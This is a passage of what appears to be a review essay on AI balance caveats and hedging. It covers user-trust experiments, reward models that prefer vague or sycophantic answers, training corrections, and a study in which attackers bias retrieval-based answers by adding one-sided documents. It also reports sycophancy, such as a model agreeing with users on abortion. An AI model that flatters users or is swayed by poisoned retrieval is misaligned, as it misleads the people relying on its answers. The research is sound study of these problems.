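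Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So the contradiction did little more than cancel the credibility that an explanation adds to a wrong answer. Participants still rated the quality of the justification at 5.13 out of 7 when its figures conflicted, down from 5.59 when it was consistent.

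This suggests that people don't usually abandon an answer because something later conflicts with it. They may not notice the conflict, or may assume that the assistant knows how to resolve it. But the finding is based on three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how many people would abandon a right answer because of a contradiction.

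The contradictions also contained useful evidence, since anyone could find the right answer by dividing 213 by 430, whereas a caveat like "in some children, vaccines do cause autism" contains nothing a parent can check. Links to sources worked better than hedges or contradictions. When Kim and colleagues added links to answers without explanations, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, and agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. People clicked a link in only about 28% of these cases, but those who did were more often right.

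### Trust and accuracy

Whether a caveat helps people overall depends on how often the assistant is right. The rule for when to hedge weighs the same trade-off, but with assumed losses instead of people's measured accuracy. In the 2023 experiment, an impersonal hedge reduced people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. The AI in that experiment was right half the time, so these hedges helped slightly overall, by just under 2 points. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the hedges would lower their accuracy by 9 points. The break-even point is about 57%. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points on right answers and raised it by 8.4 on wrong ones, so they break even when the AI is right about 74% of the time. These estimates come from only eight questions, so the exact figures are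 uncertain.

Most of the experiments on AI answers used an assistant that was wrong about half the time or more, because researchers needed enough errors to study. This makes almost any warning look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. The assistant's error rate also explains how a hedge can help readers in one setting and harm them in another. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the questions were hard enough that most hedged answers were wrong, so readers would have had good reason to check them. On whether vaccines cause autism, current assistants nearly always give the right answer, so nearly everyone who rejects the answer because of a caveat is making a mistake.

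The calculation doesn't apply to the tax question, which has no right answer. A researcher could instead test whether readers know that opinion is divided and whether they can give the other side's main reasons. The caveat "Some people disagree" would tell readers that opinion is divided, but it wouldn't help them give those reasons.

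## What happens when prompts or training are changed

Claude and GPT differ in their written policies, preference data and system prompts, so comparing them can't show which of these makes an assistant add balance caveats. To find out, a researcher has to change one of these factors and hold the others fixed. Nobody seems to have done this for balance caveats, but researchers have run such experiments on vagueness, hedging, conflict avoidance and one-sided answers.

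### Retraining a reward model

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favour vague answers. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a good answer needs detail. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to cover more aspects of the topic in less depth. It then rewrote this vague version to be concrete again, at about the same length. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so that any quirks of rewriting would appear in both. Four open reward models scored each pair. For vagueness, the human judges were three of the researchers, who chose the better answer by majority vote.

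The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is slightly worse than chance.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer was vague. They had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague and left the chosen answer unchanged. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models preferred vague answers about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people about 23 points less often. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The researchers did not train an assistant with the corrected models, so the experiment does not show whether users would get less vague answers.

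The same method worked less well on sycophancy. The reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though the change is small enough to be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute it to overcorrection, because these models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. Training against hedging carries the same risk. Most reward models already give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so training one to penalize all hedges would make that fault worse.

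Fein and colleagues corrected that fault without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" and subtracted the average for plain answers, which gave them a direction that represents hedging. They removed that direction from the model's activations before it computed a score. Afterwards, the reward models still preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the options correctly, but preferred hedged answers where they ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench stayed at 70.1%.

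A similar correction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") needed more care. In one reward model, applying it at full strength raised the correlation between the confidence label the model preferred and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 because it removed useful information contained in that model's preference for confidence.

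A developer also has to know which features to correct. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a program to propose them. The program explains a reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, then tests those explanations on altered versions of the pairs. It found six suspicious preferences in one model. Retraining on rejected answers rewritten to show such features improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

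To adapt these methods to balance caveats, a researcher would need pairs of answers to both settled questions, such as those about vaccines, and contested ones, such as those about taxes. An answer about vaccines that includes "both views deserve consideration" should be rated below the same answer without it, but an answer about taxes should not be rated lower for including the phrase. A reward model trained only on the vaccine pairs might learn to score any mention of disagreement lower.

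### Retraining the assistant

Some experiments measure how changing the training data affects the assistant's answers. Liang and colleagues, who found that an AI judge's labels taught an image model to hedge, also trained the same model on labels from a rule that didn't depend on wording. It scored an answer by how many of the concepts active in the model as it processed the answer were also active for the image. On one benchmark, 43.7% of the model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there after training on the judge's labels, compared with 18.7% after training on the new ones. The model also became less thorough, covering 48.0% of the objects in a second set of pictures instead of 54.3%. These figures measure invented objects rather than hedges, but they suggest that a developer can stop rewarding a style by checking answers directly against the evidence.

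Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to character training in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show one of several traits, including conflict avoidance and overconfidence. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to show the trait. For 5% of the prompts in the next stage, they added preference pairs in which only the chosen answer showed it. This instilled every trait they tried. A developer could therefore unintentionally introduce a habit of smoothing over disagreement through a small part of the training data.

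They then tried to prevent the model from learning each trait. One method, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty for the unwanted feature:

*r*′(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − *k* × *s*(*y*)

where *r*(*y*) is the original reward for answer *y*, *s*(*y*) measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier worked example, a balancing paragraph added 0.20 to the reward, and training raised its share of answers from 20% to 65%. If *s* is 1 for answers with the paragraph and 0 for the rest, a *k* of 0.20 cancels the advantage and the share stays at 20%. A *k* of 0.40 pushes it down to about 3%, on taxes as well as vaccines unless *s* distinguishes them.

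Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. For balance caveats, the instruction might be "end by noting that others disagree". The model learns to show the trait when instructed to, and the developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Both methods substantially reduced the planted traits, though the amount varied by trait.

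Habits that arose naturally were harder to remove. Preference training had made the model more sycophantic about speculative physics, and the best available correction reduced this by an amount that could be due to chance. Bhalla and colleagues think the habit was too entangled with the model's general behaviour. Their corrections also affected habits they weren't aimed at. Training against bold text, for example, tended to reduce emojis and tables too. A developer who wants to remove false balance about vaccines but keep fair remarks about taxes and useful warnings about side effects would face both problems.

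Predicting a habit is easier than removing it. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of chosen and rejected answers before training to predict how those features would change. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the changes, and 58% for changes specific to one kind of prompt. A developer could use the prompt-specific predictions to check whether a dataset rewards balancing sentences in answers to medical questions.

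Hedged training text may also weaken a model's position. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models on small sets of passages about animal welfare and varied ten features of the writing. Hedged passages made the models' reasoning less favourable to animal welfare, by 0.142 points on the study's scale for a Llama model and 0.095 for a Mistral model. For comparison, passages that described more intense harm made the Mistral model's reasoning 0.110 points more favourable. The study measured the models' stance rather than how much they hedged, and animal welfare is partly a question of values. Still, example answers with needless caveats might teach a model to doubt the claim as well as to add the caveat.

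No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a written list of traits like Anthropic's and then counted its balance caveats. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports a related experiment, which trained a Llama model on political answers labelled by slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then prompted it for an "UNBIASED" answer, a label it never saw in training. The experiment measured even-handedness on Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, not the number of caveats.

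### Changing the prompt

A system prompt is the easiest thing to change, and Anthropic reports that it "can make a substantial difference to Claude's responses" on political topics. The company doesn't give figures comparing Claude with and without the prompt, and it adds that the method isn't foolproof. An outsider could measure the difference, because Anthropic has published the Paired Prompts questions, the grading instructions and the wording of Claude's system prompt. In a separate report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harm, but this is little evidence about their effect on balance.

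In the Stanford study, answers seemed less biased to readers when the prompt included an instruction to be neutral. The language of the request also matters. In *Clash of Languages*, the gap in hedging between texts for and against a position was about 1.6 times the average in English and German, but among the smallest in Swahili and Japanese. A developer who tests a new instruction only in English could therefore easily misjudge its effect in other languages.

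*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a balancing instruction. It studied systems that search a collection of documents and give the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them. An attacker can bias such a system by adding many accurate documents that all argue for the same side.

Yang and colleagues used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. They added one-sided documents until these made up an average of 18.9% of the debate material on each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a short answer to each question from five documents, and a grader model scored each answer +1 for supporting the proposal, −1 for opposing it and 0 for neutral. The table gives the average scores.

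| What the model received | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Same documents, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction was to "weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly" and, if the question was "genuinely contested", to reflect that in the answer. It included a warning that the documents might be unbalanced and that a long or emphatic one shouldn't decide the answer. On its own, the instruction removed about a third of the slant in one direction and a tenth in the other. Changing the documents did much more, because an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from them. A small classifier labelled each document as for, against or neutral, and the system selected two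 for, two against and one neutral.

Yang and colleagues also compared the original system with the full method when nobody had added one-sided documents. On a scale from 1 to 5, another model rated coverage of the arguments 4.00 for the original system and 4.51 for the full method. Accuracy and support from the sources were about the same. Two people who rated 50 of the answer pairs also preferred the full method's coverage. The full method changed both the documents and the instruction, so this comparison doesn't show how much the instruction contributed.

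The average score near zero could come from 210 neutral answers or from equal numbers of firm answers on each side. The grader did not record whether an answer took a side and then added a caveat, so the study shows that the method reduces slant but not how it affects caveats.

### When balancing creates false balance

The method makes sense for the questions Yang and colleagues chose, which have no widely accepted answer, but the same system could do harm if someone asked it whether vaccines cause autism. Suppose the search returns 50 documents, of which 45 report no link, three are neutral and two claim a link. The selection rule searches all 50 if necessary, so both documents that claim a link would reach the model, alongside two that report none. Documents claiming a link would rise from 4% of the search results to 40% of what the model reads.

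The words "genuinely contested" are meant to prevent this, but the model has to judge whether a question is contested from documents the system has already balanced. The classifier also mislabelled two documents supporting voting machines as opposing them, because they made their case by attacking online voting. It could make the same mistake with an article that angrily attacks a vaccine scare.

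The instruction to weigh evidence even-handedly can be read in two ways. It can mean holding both sides to the same standard, so that large studies that found no link outweigh a small, flawed study that reported one. Or it can mean giving both sides the same weight, which is false balance. A model that compares only the strongest evidence on each side may also overlook how much more evidence one side has.

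A safer instruction would tell the model to apply the same standards to every source, consider the amount of evidence as well as its quality, and say plainly when it favours one answer. It would ask for balance only on the parts of a question that depend on values. Researchers should test it on both settled and disputed questions, since an instruction that improves answers about taxes might worsen answers about vaccines.

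### Rewriting the vaccine answer

Four changes to the text itself could keep useful qualifications and remove misleading ones. The best supported is to state the conclusion together with the strength of the evidence. The experiments on climate change and economics suggest that this only partly offsets false balance, so the vaccine answer should also omit the sentence that contradicts the conclusion.

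A second change is to put each qualification beside the claim it qualifies. The experiment that marked uncertainty on individual words supports this only indirectly. It found that people relied on the AI more, which is good only when the answer is right.

An assistant can also say who disagrees and how common their view is among people who have studied the question. "Some people disagree" could refer to half of all doctors or to a few campaigners. Readers can still give a dissenter too much weight after being told that few others agree, so the assistant should also give the dissenters' main reason and answer it.

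The last change is to drop a closing that adds nothing, like the empty remarks that Claude penalized as a grader in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers miss such sentences when they are removed.

With these changes, the vaccine answer might read:

> No, vaccines do not cause autism. The evidence is very strong. Decades of research, including large studies, have found no link. Some parents suspect one because the first signs of autism often appear around the age when children get their vaccines, but the timing is a coincidence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website in November 2025 to suggest a possible link, but this contradicts that research.

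This version explains the disagreement more fully than "some people disagree" did, without suggesting that the two sides have equal support. It leaves out the uninformative remark that no study can exclude a tiny effect, and it doesn't mention fevers because the parent asked about autism. If the parent were deciding whether to vaccinate, the answer should cover side effects in a separate sentence.

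The tax answer needs different treatment. If the user wants a verdict, the assistant can say that it favours higher taxes because it gives more weight to equality, and that someone who cares more about letting people keep their earnings could reasonably conclude the opposite. If the user only wants to understand the issue, the assistant can give both cases without a verdict. Either way, the answer already covers the disagreement, so the closing caveat is unnecessary.

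### The costs of removing caveats

Removing caveats has risks, the most obvious being overconfidence, and no experiment has measured them all together. The rewritten vaccine answer can be firm because the evidence is strong, but a model trained to write that way might be just as firm about a supplement that probably doesn't work. Bhalla and colleagues instilled overconfidence with the same small share of altered data that instilled conflict avoidance, so a developer trying to correct one could cause the other. Developers would do well to track both how many wrong answers a model states without a hedge and how many right answers it undercuts.

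On value questions, a model that stops hedging may simply agree with the user, as GPT did on abortion in Timoneda's tests, which is hardly better than a balance caveat. A firm verdict that ignores the user's politics can displease users who disagree with it. People in the PARETO study liked answers written for the opposing side much less than balanced ones. A developer who removes caveats from every topic at once would probably get complaints that the answers about taxes are biased, and might respond by restoring the caveats on vaccines as well.
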